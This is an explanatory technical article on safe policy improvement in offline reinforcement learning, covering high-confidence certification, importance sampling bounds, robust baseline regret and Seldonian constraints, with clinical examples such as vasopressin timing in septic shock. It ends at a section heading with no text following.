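# Safe policy improvement: certifying that a new policy is no worse than the old one, and what that costs in capability

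## What it means to certify that a new policy is no worse than the old one

Safe policy improvement (SPI) is a problem in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with choosing sequences of actions to collect as much reward as possible. An organisation has a rule for making decisions, called a policy, and a log of what happened under that rule. It wants a better policy, and a guarantee before anyone uses it that it will not perform worse than the old one. SPI methods are a kind of offline reinforcement learning, which means they learn only from the existing log, without trying anything new.

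Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), gives an early formal definition of the problem. It starts with doctors treating a disease that is sometimes fatal. Their current way of treating patients is already a policy, and Thomas would call a replacement safe only if it is guaranteed, with high confidence, to be at least as good. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) describes the same situation from the perspective of a hospital or product manager, who will not usually deploy an untested strategy without some assurance about how it compares with the current one.

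Patients in septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection, receive norepinephrine, and some also receive a second drug, vasopressin. The best time to add vasopressin is uncertain. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for this from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. In records from 227 other hospitals, clinicians had started vasopressin in 31% of patients, while the learned rule would have started it in 87%. Researchers could test whether to switch to the rule in a randomised trial, but a trial compares only a few rules at a time. The one described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* compares two dose thresholds for starting the drug. The SPI problem is to determine how far the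 existing records alone can settle whether to switch.

### States, policies and the estimated model

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In the vasopressin study, it consisted of a patient's fixed characteristics and 14 measurements for each hour. An action is a choice available in a state, here whether to start vasopressin. A reward is a number given after each action to measure how well things are going. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated it from in-hospital death, blood pressure, blood lactate, an organ failure score and the norepinephrine dose.

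The discounted return of one run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, explains that a γ near 1 gives weight to long-term outcomes such as survival, while a γ near 0 gives weight to quick physiological improvement. The vasopressin study used a γ of 0.99, so a reward in the last of its 120 hours counted about 30% as much as the same reward in the first. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its performance J(π) is its expected discounted return.

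The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is an idealisation, because the recorded state can omit things that affect what happens next. The vasopressin data, for instance, did not include the source of a patient's infection.

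The baseline policy is the one the new policy has to match, normally the one that produced the log. It need not be a formula: Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, point out that nobody can expect to know the functional form of a doctor's behaviour. The log itself is a list of entries, each with a state, an action, the reward and the next state. From it one can build an estimated model, for which Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, give the usual formulas. If N(s, a) is the number of times the log shows action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of times s′ followed, then

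P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a),

and the estimated reward is the average of the rewards logged for that pair. An action with no entries has no average. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, simply disable it in that state.

### The condition

A method achieves safe policy improvement if the policy it returns satisfies

Pr[ J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

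Both performances are the true ones in the real environment, not the values that the estimated model assigns. The slack ζ (zeta) is the shortfall the user will tolerate. If the baseline earns 0.40 and ζ is 0.05, a policy earning 0.35 still passes. Despite its name, safe policy improvement with such a slack need not produce any improvement, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) states explicitly. The failure probability δ (delta) is the permitted chance that the certificate is wrong.

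Kalimouttou and colleagues issued no certificate of this kind, but their figures illustrate the two quantities. They estimated that the learned rule would earn 31 more reward than the clinicians did over all the validation records (95% confidence interval 15 to 52), and 15 more among the 628 validation patients from the California hospitals (−48 to 129). The lower end of each interval can be treated as a bound that fails with probability 0.025, though only roughly, because these are bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data. The full set would then support the new rule with ζ = 0, since its lower bound is 15. The 628 patients would support it only with ζ = 48, a weak guarantee that allows the new rule to earn up to 48 less than the clinicians did.

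The bound δ applies to the whole procedure, not to any single policy it returns. Suppose a thousand hospitals each run the same procedure on their own logs with δ = 0.05. On average, no more than 50 of them should end up with a policy worse than the condition allows. Hospitals whose data are too weak keep the baseline and count as successes, so if only 60 hospitals receive a new policy, the guarantee still allows 50 of those 60 to be bad. Thomas illustrates this with a deliberately useless algorithm that reports "no solution found" with probability 1 − δ. It meets the definition even if every policy it does return is bad.

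To judge a method, one needs to know how often it returns a worse policy and how often it returns a better one. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports both, as a mistake rate and an improvement rate. Its method had a mistake rate of at most 0.05 over more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data.

### Why the best policy on paper can be worse in practice

Petrik and colleagues note that the obvious way to use a log, which is to estimate a model from it and deploy the policy that performs best in that model, does not guarantee a safe policy.

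Suppose a standard treatment has cured 600 of 1,000 patients, and its true cure rate is 60%. Doctors have also tried ten alternatives on two patients each, and every alternative has a true cure rate of 40%. The chance that a given alternative cured both its patients is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the chance that at least one of the ten did is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. When that happens, the optimiser picks a treatment with a perfect record in the estimated model, predicts a cure rate of 100%, and gets 40%. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest one favours treatments whose estimates are too high by chance. In a sequence of decisions, one such overestimate also raises the estimated value of every earlier action that leads towards it.

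More data per action helps. With 50 trials of each alternative, the chance that any of them shows a cure rate above 60% drops to about 1.4%. Average performance under plain optimisation is then 59.7%, but in the worst 1% of possible logs it still chooses a treatment that cures 40%. These failures barely change the average, so researchers in the field report the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk), which is the mean performance over the worst 1% of repeated training runs. In this example it is 40%.

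Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, tested plain optimisation on a five-by-five grid that an agent has to cross. The baseline earns 0.4 and the best possible policy earns 0.6. They generated a log, trained a policy on it and computed the policy's true performance, repeating this 100,000 times. Plain optimisation beat the baseline on average, but it did not improve steadily with more data and fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large logs. Although the grid has only 25 states and four actions, the baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large log had only one or two entries for some state-action pairs.

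They then collected logs with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. The erratic behaviour disappeared, and plain optimisation became safe at 100 logged runs. This is good evidence that the cause was too little data on particular actions rather than too little data overall. In a harder task, steering a simulated helicopter with a neural network trained on 10,000 to 30,000 logged steps, plain optimisation performed well below the baseline even on average.

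Laroche and colleagues found that, on randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, plain optimisation was among the best methods for both safety and average performance. It failed the 1%-CVaR test when the baseline was very good. A certificate therefore matters most when the current policy is already competent, because a mistake can then cause a larger drop in performance.

Petrik and colleagues show that the best policy in the estimated model falls short of the truly best one by at most 2γR/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, where R is the largest possible reward. A single badly logged state-action pair can determine that largest error. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 19,800R, but the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200R. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the largest error is below about 0.01.

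Certification depends on coverage, which is how often the log contains the situations and actions that a given policy would use. Coverage is commonly expressed as a ratio. If a policy would spend 20% of its time on a situation-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the log, the ratio for that pair is 200. Many proofs assume that such ratios stay below some constant for every policy one could run, but Sharma and colleagues object that in real data sets the constant can be arbitrarily large. *LEASE* (2024) uses a milder assumption that compares the log with the visits of only one policy. In the vasopressin records, 2,362 patients received the drug from their clinicians and would also have received it under the learned rule, but the clinicians and the rule chose the same hour for only 338 of them (14%). The log therefore contains less data on vasopressin given at the times the new rule would choose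 than on vasopressin overall.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate compares expected returns, so it is only as good as the reward. Thomas recalls Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a goal-seeking machine does what it was asked to do, not what it should have been asked to do. The choice of reward also matters in practice. When Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted every component of their reward equally, the link between following the rule and lower mortality was no longer statistically significant.

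Some harms never enter the reward. The vasopressin study had no data on survivors' later physical or mental health, so a rule that saved lives but left survivors with lasting disabilities would have looked excellent. Certifying several outcomes at once is a partial remedy, since it helps only with harms that somebody thought to measure. The method in *SNPL* (2025) returns a new policy only if the lower bound on every chosen guardrail outcome clears its threshold, and otherwise returns the baseline.

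The guarantee also assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the log. Thomas gives two examples where they don't: a robot's parts have worn since the data were collected, or bacteria have become resistant to a drug. The guarantee can also fail when the log omits something that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and a larger log of the same kind would not fix this. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimate that a hidden factor that raised both adherence to the rule and mortality by more than 45% could account for their whole result.

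The certificate also does not measure how good the new policy is in absolute terms. On the grid of Laroche and colleagues, a method that always returned the baseline would satisfy the condition but stay at 0.4, even though 0.6 is achievable.

"Safe" has other meanings in reinforcement learning, and they are easy to confuse. In SPI, the danger comes from uncertainty about the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, which are fixed but can only be estimated imperfectly from the log. In safe exploration, the learner is still acting in the world and must avoid disasters while it gathers data. Engelen and colleagues observe that safe exploration methods limit the learner's experiments but still depend on them, whereas an SPI method runs none.

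Hard constraints forbid certain states, or cap the probability of reaching them, whatever the reward. SPI has no such limits, so Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, a filter that removes actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state. Expected return is an average, and a policy can raise it while making a rare catastrophe more common. Nor does matching the baseline's return make a new policy safe if the baseline was itself dangerous.

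### Three ways to obtain a certificate

One approach is to train a new policy on part of the log and test the finished policy on the rest. The test computes a lower bound on the policy's performance, typically by reweighting the logged runs, and the policy is released only if that bound exceeds the baseline's performance.

Another approach is to choose the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline, which Petrik and colleagues call minimising robust baseline regret. A policy's worst case is the environment, among all those compatible with the log, where its advantage is smallest.

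The remaining approach is to copy the baseline where there is little data, as Laroche and colleagues do in safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). When an action has too few entries in the log, SPIBB gives it exactly the probability that the baseline did, and optimises only over the other actions.

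## Testing a candidate policy on held-out data before release

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned the held-out test into a full procedure of the same name. The user chooses the failure probability δ and a performance threshold for the new policy, which for safe policy improvement is J(baseline) − ζ. The method then returns either one policy or "no solution found", in which case the baseline stays in use.

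### One candidate and one test

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Put one fifth of the logged runs in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Compute from the test set a lower bound on the candidate's performance that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Release the candidate if the bound reaches the threshold. Otherwise answer "no solution found".

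In the step 2 search, Thomas and colleagues use the training runs to predict the lower bound that the larger test set would give for each policy they consider. Among the policies they expect to pass, they choose the one with the highest estimated performance. If they expect none to pass, they choose the one with the highest predicted bound. The search can use any estimate, even a biased one, without weakening the guarantee, because a poor search can only lead to a failed test.

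The search has to produce a single candidate because each extra test is another chance to release a bad policy. Suppose the search kept two candidates, tested both on the same runs and released whichever passed. Each test passes a bad policy with probability up to δ, so if both candidates are bad, the chance of releasing one can be as high as 2δ. If twenty bad candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. A real search compares far more than twenty policies, so a bound computed on the same data as the search would guarantee very little.

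A developer can test several candidates if each test is stricter. With k candidates, running each test at level δ/k keeps the total error below δ. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses lower bounds on improvement that hold for all candidates simultaneously. It selects the candidate with the highest bound and keeps the current policy if no bound is positive. This guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the sample grows.

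The original guarantee has two limits. First, it covers only one use of the test, and repeated use raises the total chance of error (an erratum corrects the paper's figure for this). Second, the threshold is a fixed number. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the baseline's performance, and δ does not cover the error in that estimate. The error should be small when the log contains many runs of the baseline, because one can average their returns.

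### Estimating a new policy's return from old runs

The test must estimate how well the candidate would do using only runs from the old policy. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to runs that the candidate would have produced more often than the old policy.

Let h be a complete run, with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …. Under a policy π its probability is

p_π(h) = P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

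Dividing this probability under the new policy by the same probability under the old one gives the importance weight. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, which leaves

w(h) = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ).

So one can compute the weight without knowing anything about how the environment works. The importance-weighted return is w(h)R(h), where R(h) is the run's return. Its average over runs of the old policy is

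Σ p_old(h) · [p_new(h) / p_old(h)] · R(h) = Σ p_new(h) · R(h) = J(new).

The estimate is therefore unbiased. For example, a treatment might have two doses, each either high or low. The old policy chooses each dose by a fair coin flip, and the new policy chooses high each time with probability 0.9.

| Doses | Return | Probability, old | Probability, new | Weight | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
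| High, high | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 2.592 |
| High, low | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.180 |
| Low, high | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.180 |
| Low, low | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.008 |

The old policy earns 0.5 on average. The new one would earn 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.74. Each row has probability 0.25 under the old policy, so the last column also averages 0.74. But every individual estimate is far from 0.74. Three runs in four give 0.18 or less, and the fourth gives 2.592.

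The derivation requires the old policy to have some chance of taking every action the new one would take. If it never takes some of them, the sum omits their contribution. If returns cannot be negative, the estimate is then too low on average, which is safe for a lower bound. The method also requires the probabilities π_old(a | s), which a website can record if a program chooses its advertisements. Hospitals usually don't have these probabilities, because doctors follow no known formula. They can be estimated, but the certificate then depends on that estimate too.

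Thomas shows how uneven weighted returns become over longer runs. His example is a gridworld, a small maze of squares, with runs of up to 100 steps. The old policy moved at random and scored 0.836 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new policy scored 0.900. The average of 500,000 weighted returns was also 0.900, but about 70% of them were close to zero and the largest was 68.3. An estimate from only a few runs would therefore usually be far too low, and occasionally far too high.

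### Three lower bounds

An average of such values can serve as a certificate only once we know how far it might be above the true value. Thomas and colleagues compare three ways of computing a lower bound.

A concentration inequality limits how far a sample average can stray from the true mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. Most such inequalities depend on the largest value that could occur. In Thomas's gridworld that value is about 10⁶⁰, since each of the 100 steps can multiply the weight by almost four, and so they are useless there. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, introduced a lower bound for this problem. In the form used for policy improvement, it replaces every weighted return above a cap b by b itself. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the real one. With n runs,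 capped average Ȳ and sample variance V, the bound is

Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

A high cap b makes the last term large, while a low one greatly reduces the average. Thomas and colleagues choose b on one twentieth of the test runs and compute the bound on the rest. This split is necessary because the inequality holds only if the cap is chosen independently of the data used to compute the bound, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes.

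Student's t-test gives the simpler bound X̄ − t·s/√n, where X̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the weighted returns and t is a constant from a table (about 1.65 for large n and δ = 0.05). It assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. This becomes true as n grows, but very uneven returns can require a very large n.

The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the data. It resamples the logged runs with replacement 2,000 times, computes the average of each sample, and takes roughly the fifth percentile of these averages as the lower bound, after a correction for bias and skew. It assumes the log represents the full distribution well, including rare large values that a short log may not contain.

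Thomas and colleagues call a method safe if its guarantee follows from the decision process alone, and semi-safe if it also needs an assumption that is reasonable but false. Only the concentration inequality gives a safe method, but it needs more data. In the two-dose example, if the log's average and variance happen to match the true ones, certifying at δ = 0.05 that the new policy earns more than 0.5 takes about 56 runs with the t-test and about 306 with the concentration inequality.

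To measure how conservative the bounds are, Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a gamma distribution with a true mean of 100 and a long upper tail. Over 100,000 trials, they computed 95% lower bounds from between 20 and 2,000 samples and counted how often the bound exceeded the true mean, an error allowed at most 5% of the time. The concentration inequality's bound never exceeded it. The t-test's error rate was low on small samples and approached 5% on large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed at about 5% throughout. In his dissertation, Thomas repeated the experiment with 1,000,000 trials and found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above the allowed 5% for most sample sizes.

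The gamma distribution is a mild test because its standard deviation, about 71, is less than its mean. The largest weighted return in Thomas's gridworld was 76 times the mean, so the near-correct error rates of the t-test and the bootstrap on gamma samples may not carry over to long runs. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes all three bounds as viable for checking recommendation systems at the software company Adobe before deployment. A semi-safe bound may be sensible for advertisements, where a bad week is tolerable, but it is harder to defend for a drug.

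### Mixing the new policy with the old

With little training data, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the training runs and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues counter this by searching only among mixtures of the baseline and a new policy π:

μ(a | s) = α π(a | s) + (1 − α) π_baseline(a | s).

The mixture is the baseline at α = 0 and the new policy at α = 1. If the baseline takes some action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture takes that action with probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever π is. A small α keeps the weights close to 1, so the test can measure the candidate precisely, but it also rules out most of the possible gain. In the two-dose example, a mixture with α = 0.25 chooses the high dose with probability 0.6 and earns 0.56, a gain of 0.06 instead of 0.24.

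Thomas and colleagues choose α by cross-validation, so the user does not have to set it. They divide the training runs into up to 20 parts, search on all but one, score the result on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. They then use the α with the best total score.

### How much data the experiments needed

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* used δ = 0.05 in all its experiments. In the mountain car problem, a standard benchmark, the policy must get an underpowered car up a steep hill by rocking it back and forth. With 50 logged runs, the concentration inequality never certified a new policy. With 900 runs it did, and searching over mixtures reduced the number of runs needed to 400. The t-test needed less data than the concentration inequality, and the bootstrap needed the least. At 5,000 runs, all three versions reached an optimal policy.

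Thomas and colleagues also tested a version that uses each new policy to collect more data. They ran it on the mountain car, a four-by-four gridworld and an advertising problem built from a Fortune 20 company's data. With the bootstrap, it certified improvements from as few as 50 runs. With 200 runs on the mountain car, the t-test and bootstrap versions reached a mean return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single pass over a fixed log. Better policies collect more data from the high-return parts of the problem, which tightens the bounds on further improvements.

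The methods made mistakes less often than the 5% that δ allows. Thomas and colleagues found no bad releases in the gridworld or the advertising problem, and an error rate below 0.6% on the mountain car. The advertising result is weaker evidence than the mountain car result, because they repeated the advertising experiment only ten times and the mountain car experiment 100 times. An error rate so far below 5% suggests that the tests also rejected many policies that were better than the baseline.

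In an advertising example from Thomas's dissertation, the certified improvement was about a quarter of the true improvement, even with a very large log of 100,000 runs. The baseline's click rate was 0.432%. For the new policy, the concentration inequality gave a certified lower bound of 0.447%, an improvement of 3.5%. The policy's true rate was 0.4957%, an improvement of 14.7%.

### Why long runs are a problem

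The importance weight is a product with one factor for each decision, and products of many factors spread out quickly. Let ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) be the factor at one step. Its average under the old policy is 1. The chi-square divergence c between the two policies at that step is the average of (ρ − 1)², so the average of ρ² is 1 + c. If each of T steps has the same divergence c, independently of the others, the average of the squared weight is

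E[w²] = E[ρ₁²] · E[ρ₂²] · … · E[ρ_T²] = (1 + c)ᵀ.

As a rule of thumb, n weighted runs carry about as much information as n / (1 + c)ᵀ runs of the new policy. Suppose the old policy still chooses each dose by a coin flip, but there are now 120 doses, as many as the hourly decisions in the vasopressin study.

| Chance of a high dose under the new policy | Divergence c per step | (1 + c)¹²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
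| 0.55 | 0.01 | 3.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 111 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 6 × 10²⁵ |

With 10,000 logged runs, moving from 0.50 to 0.55 leaves the equivalent of about 3,000 runs, and moving to 0.60 leaves about 90. No log could be large enough to test the move to 0.90. Mixing the new policy with the baseline helps because giving the new policy weight α reduces the divergence from c to α²c. The table's middle and top rows are the last row's policy mixed at α = 0.25 and α = 0.125. So for long runs, the test can certify only policies that differ slightly from the baseline at each step, or that differ from it at only a few steps.

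The independence assumption makes the formula exact, but the exponential growth does not depend on it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Estimators with less variance

Researchers have proposed several estimators that reduce this variance, and each gives something up. Per-decision importance sampling uses the fact that a reward cannot depend on later actions. It weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point:

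Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ · (ρ₁ρ₂ … ρₜ).

The estimate remains unbiased. In Thomas's gridworld, the largest single value fell from 68.3 to 1.6. But because rewards could be negative, the lowest possible value fell from zero to about −10⁵⁸, which makes the estimator useless with the concentration inequality. Thomas fixed this by subtracting the lowest possible reward from every reward and adding the total back at the end, but the largest value then rose to 60.5. Theocharous and colleagues avoid the problem in most of their advertising applications because a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, so no reward is negative.

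Per-decision weights do not always help, either. Liu and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which these weights raise the variance from 0.12 to 0.245, because errors at different steps reinforce one another. They also prove that the variance cannot rise when runs with large weights tend to have large weighted rewards too. This condition is plausible if the new policy is close to optimal.

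One can also weight each reward by how much more often the new policy would reach that state and action at that time than the old policy would, ignoring the path that led there. Liu and colleagues show that under suitable conditions the variance then grows only with the square of the number of steps. Unlike ordinary importance sampling, this method requires the Markov property. Their analysis also assumes the visit ratios are known, but in practice one has to estimate them from the log.

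Weighted importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The result can never exceed the largest return in the log, so its variance is much lower. But it is biased, because with a single run the weight cancels and the estimate is just that run's return under the old policy. Thomas and colleagues use this estimator to choose the candidate, where bias doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Thomas warns against relying on a related weighted estimator in the test itself. If the new policy is worse than the one that produced the log, which is the case a certificate is meant to rule out, the bound may hold only for the old policy's performance.

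Doubly robust estimators add a model that predicts returns. For a single decision, with q̂(s, a) the predicted reward and q̂(s, π_new) its average over the new policy's actions, the estimate is

q̂(s, π_new) + ρ · (r − q̂(s, a)).

The importance weight now multiplies only the model's error. The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the model is correct, even if the other is wrong. With a perfect model of the two-dose example, the version for several decisions would give exactly 0.74 on every run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that, in Markov problems, the lowest variance such methods can achieve grows polynomially with the number of steps instead of exponentially. Reaching that minimum requires estimates of both the model and the weights that improve fast enough as data accumulate. If the model is poor, large weights multiply large errors, and most of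 the reduction in variance is lost. Direct methods drop the weights and use the model alone. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes them as lower in variance but potentially biased, and a bound that ignores this bias cannot certify the new policy.

### Tighter bounds since 2025

Other recent work keeps the weighted returns and improves the inequality. *STaR-Bets* (2025) explains that empirical Bernstein bounds, the usual inequalities based on the sample variance, sacrifice tightness on small samples for a simple formula. A bound derived from betting can be tighter.

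A gambler who doubts the claim that the new policy's return is only ν starts with 1 unit of money. On each run she stakes a fraction f of what she has, and a weighted return of Y multiplies her wealth by 1 − f + fY/ν. If the claim is true, this factor averages 1, so the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If her wealth does reach 1/δ, one can reject ν. The lower bound is the smallest ν that the data do not reject. This method suits weighted returns because it requires only that they are never negative, so they need no upper limit or cap.

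In the two-dose example, a gambler who stakes 15% of her wealth on each run against the claim that the new policy earns 0.5 increases her wealth by about 3.2% per run. Her wealth passes 20 (1/0.05) times its starting value after about 96 runs, whereas the concentration inequality needed 306. The t-test needs only about 56 runs but, unlike the bet, it relies on the normal approximation.

The best fraction to stake depends on the data and is not known in advance. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) therefore spreads the initial money over all possible fractions at once. This reduces the final money by at most a factor of √(π(n + 1)) compared with the best fixed fraction, which raises the number of runs needed in the example to about 200 at most. The method has nothing to tune, its error scales with the standard deviation of the weighted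 returns, and it outperformed the existing methods in the paper's experiments on choosing among policies. However, those results are for problems with a single decision per run, and a tighter inequality does not change the (1 + c)ᵀ growth of the weights.

Some of the new bounds also remain valid when the data are checked repeatedly. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) combines doubly robust estimates with confidence sequences, bounds that hold simultaneously at every sample size. An analyst can check the bound after each new observation and stop when it is high enough, without raising the error rate.

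*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of long runs more directly. It estimates a model from the log, uses the model to generate artificial logs, and measures how much the estimated return varies across these logs. Because the model joins pieces of different runs, the method can also use incomplete runs. It gave tighter intervals than its competitors in most of the paper's simulations. Its guarantee is only asymptotic, which makes it semi-safe in the terms of Thomas and colleagues, and it is limited to problems with a finite number of states and actions. *PERRY* (2025) also computes confidence intervals from both real and synthetic data.

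In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) apply the held-out test to a program that chooses which of several language models to call. Their design makes small changes to the policy easier to certify. They keep each factor ρ between 1 − η and 1 + η, so the step size η also trades caution against gain. They then estimate the improvement instead of the new policy's full return, because the improvement has a smaller range and so gives a tighter bound. With η = 0.1 and five decisions, a weighted return can be as large as 1.61 times the maximum return, while the estimated improvement is at most 0.61 times the maximum. Liu and Xiong collect fresh test runs under the current policy for each round, so their method is not purely offline. In their controlled tasks, it never accepted a harmful update.

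### Constraints other than the return

The test does not have to concern the return. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), let the user define a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where a value above zero is unacceptable. They require an algorithm that turns data D into a policy A(D) to satisfy

Pr[ g(A(D)) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, let the user set several constraints on undesirable behaviour, each with its own allowed probability of violation, δ. Safe policy improvement is the special case in which the undesirable behaviour is a drop in expected return. These algorithms usually split the data, choose a candidate using one part, and test it on the held-out part.

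Their reinforcement learning experiment concerned type 1 diabetes, with a policy that determines how much insulin a patient injects before a meal. Too little leaves blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low. Using a detailed simulator of human metabolism, they compared a Seldonian algorithm with a standard one that also used importance sampling but returned whichever policy had the best estimated performance. The standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward already included a penalty for it. The Seldonian algorithm, whose policies had to pass a separate test on low blood sugar, never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

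Two hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The conditions were also favourable, because each run lasted one day and the weights had little opportunity to multiply. The algorithm was "quasi-Seldonian", meaning that it relied on approximations such as the normal distribution. The experiment does show that a penalty in the reward differs from a constraint with its own test. An optimiser can trade a penalty against other rewards, or underestimate it by chance, but a policy that fails the constraint's test is not released.

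*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split and test to the harmfulness of a language model's answers. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but cannot regulate one that somebody else has already trained. The owner of such a policy could still run the safety test on it, but a failed test would not show how to make the policy acceptable.

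## Maximising the worst-case difference from the baseline

A held-out test accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. If the log supports a new treatment rule for common patients but not for rare ones, the test may reject the whole rule, and the common patients lose its benefit. Petrik and colleagues wanted a method that could use the new rule where the log is informative and the old one elsewhere. Their method, minimising robust baseline regret, uses the set of all environments consistent with the log instead of a single estimated model.

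### The set of compatible environments

The estimated model P̂ is the centre of the set. For each state-action pair, Petrik and colleagues allow any transition probabilities P whose total absolute difference from P̂ is at most e(s, a):

Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ e(s, a), where e(s, a) = √( 2 ln(|S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) / N(s, a) ).

The sum runs over all next states s′. The numbers of states and actions are |S| and |A|, and N(s, a) is the number of log entries for the pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment satisfies all these inequalities at once and so belongs to the set. For simplicity, Petrik and colleagues treat the rewards as known.

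On a grid with 25 states and four actions, with δ = 0.05, e is about √(49.9/N). Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so e places no limit on the transitions of a state-action pair with 12 entries or fewer. Reducing e to 0.1 requires about 5,000 entries for that pair.

The method returns the policy π that maximises

min over M in the set of [ J_M(π) − J_M(baseline) ],

where J_M is performance in environment M. The baseline scores zero in every environment, so the maximum is at least zero. If the true environment is in the set, the new policy's real advantage is at least as large as its worst-case advantage. The guarantee therefore holds with slack ζ = 0, and it can fail only if the set misses the true environment, which happens with probability at most δ.

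This approach does not need a held-out part of the log, because whether the set contains the true environment does not depend on how many policies the search compares. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), which studies when an agent can rely on a learned model of its world, likewise notes that such a guarantee needs no correction for the number of policies. However, the set has to be wider, because the bound must hold for every state-action pair simultaneously.

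### Comparing both policies in the same environment

The usual test asks whether the new policy's worst case is at least as good as the baseline's best case:

min over M of J_M(new) ≥ max over M of J_M(baseline).

The two sides of the comparison can refer to different environments. Petrik and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state example. In the first state, the log is precise, and the new policy takes an action worth 1 more than the baseline's. In the second state, both policies act alike, but the outcome could be very good or very bad, and the log is not enough to determine which.

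| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Return of the new policy | 11 | −9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The new policy is better by 1 in both environments. The usual test rejects it because its worst case, −9, is below the baseline's best case, 10. The test would also reject the baseline as a replacement for itself, since −10 is less than 10. Uncertainty that affects both policies equally has no bearing on which is better, and taking the difference within each environment removes it.

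Control engineers also have to choose a baseline. *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025) compares a controller with an ideal one that is given future disturbances in advance. Designing the ideal controller for a single nominal version of the system gave conservative results, while matching it to each possible version showed more accurately how far the real controller fell short of the ideal.

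### Why a coin flip can be the best policy

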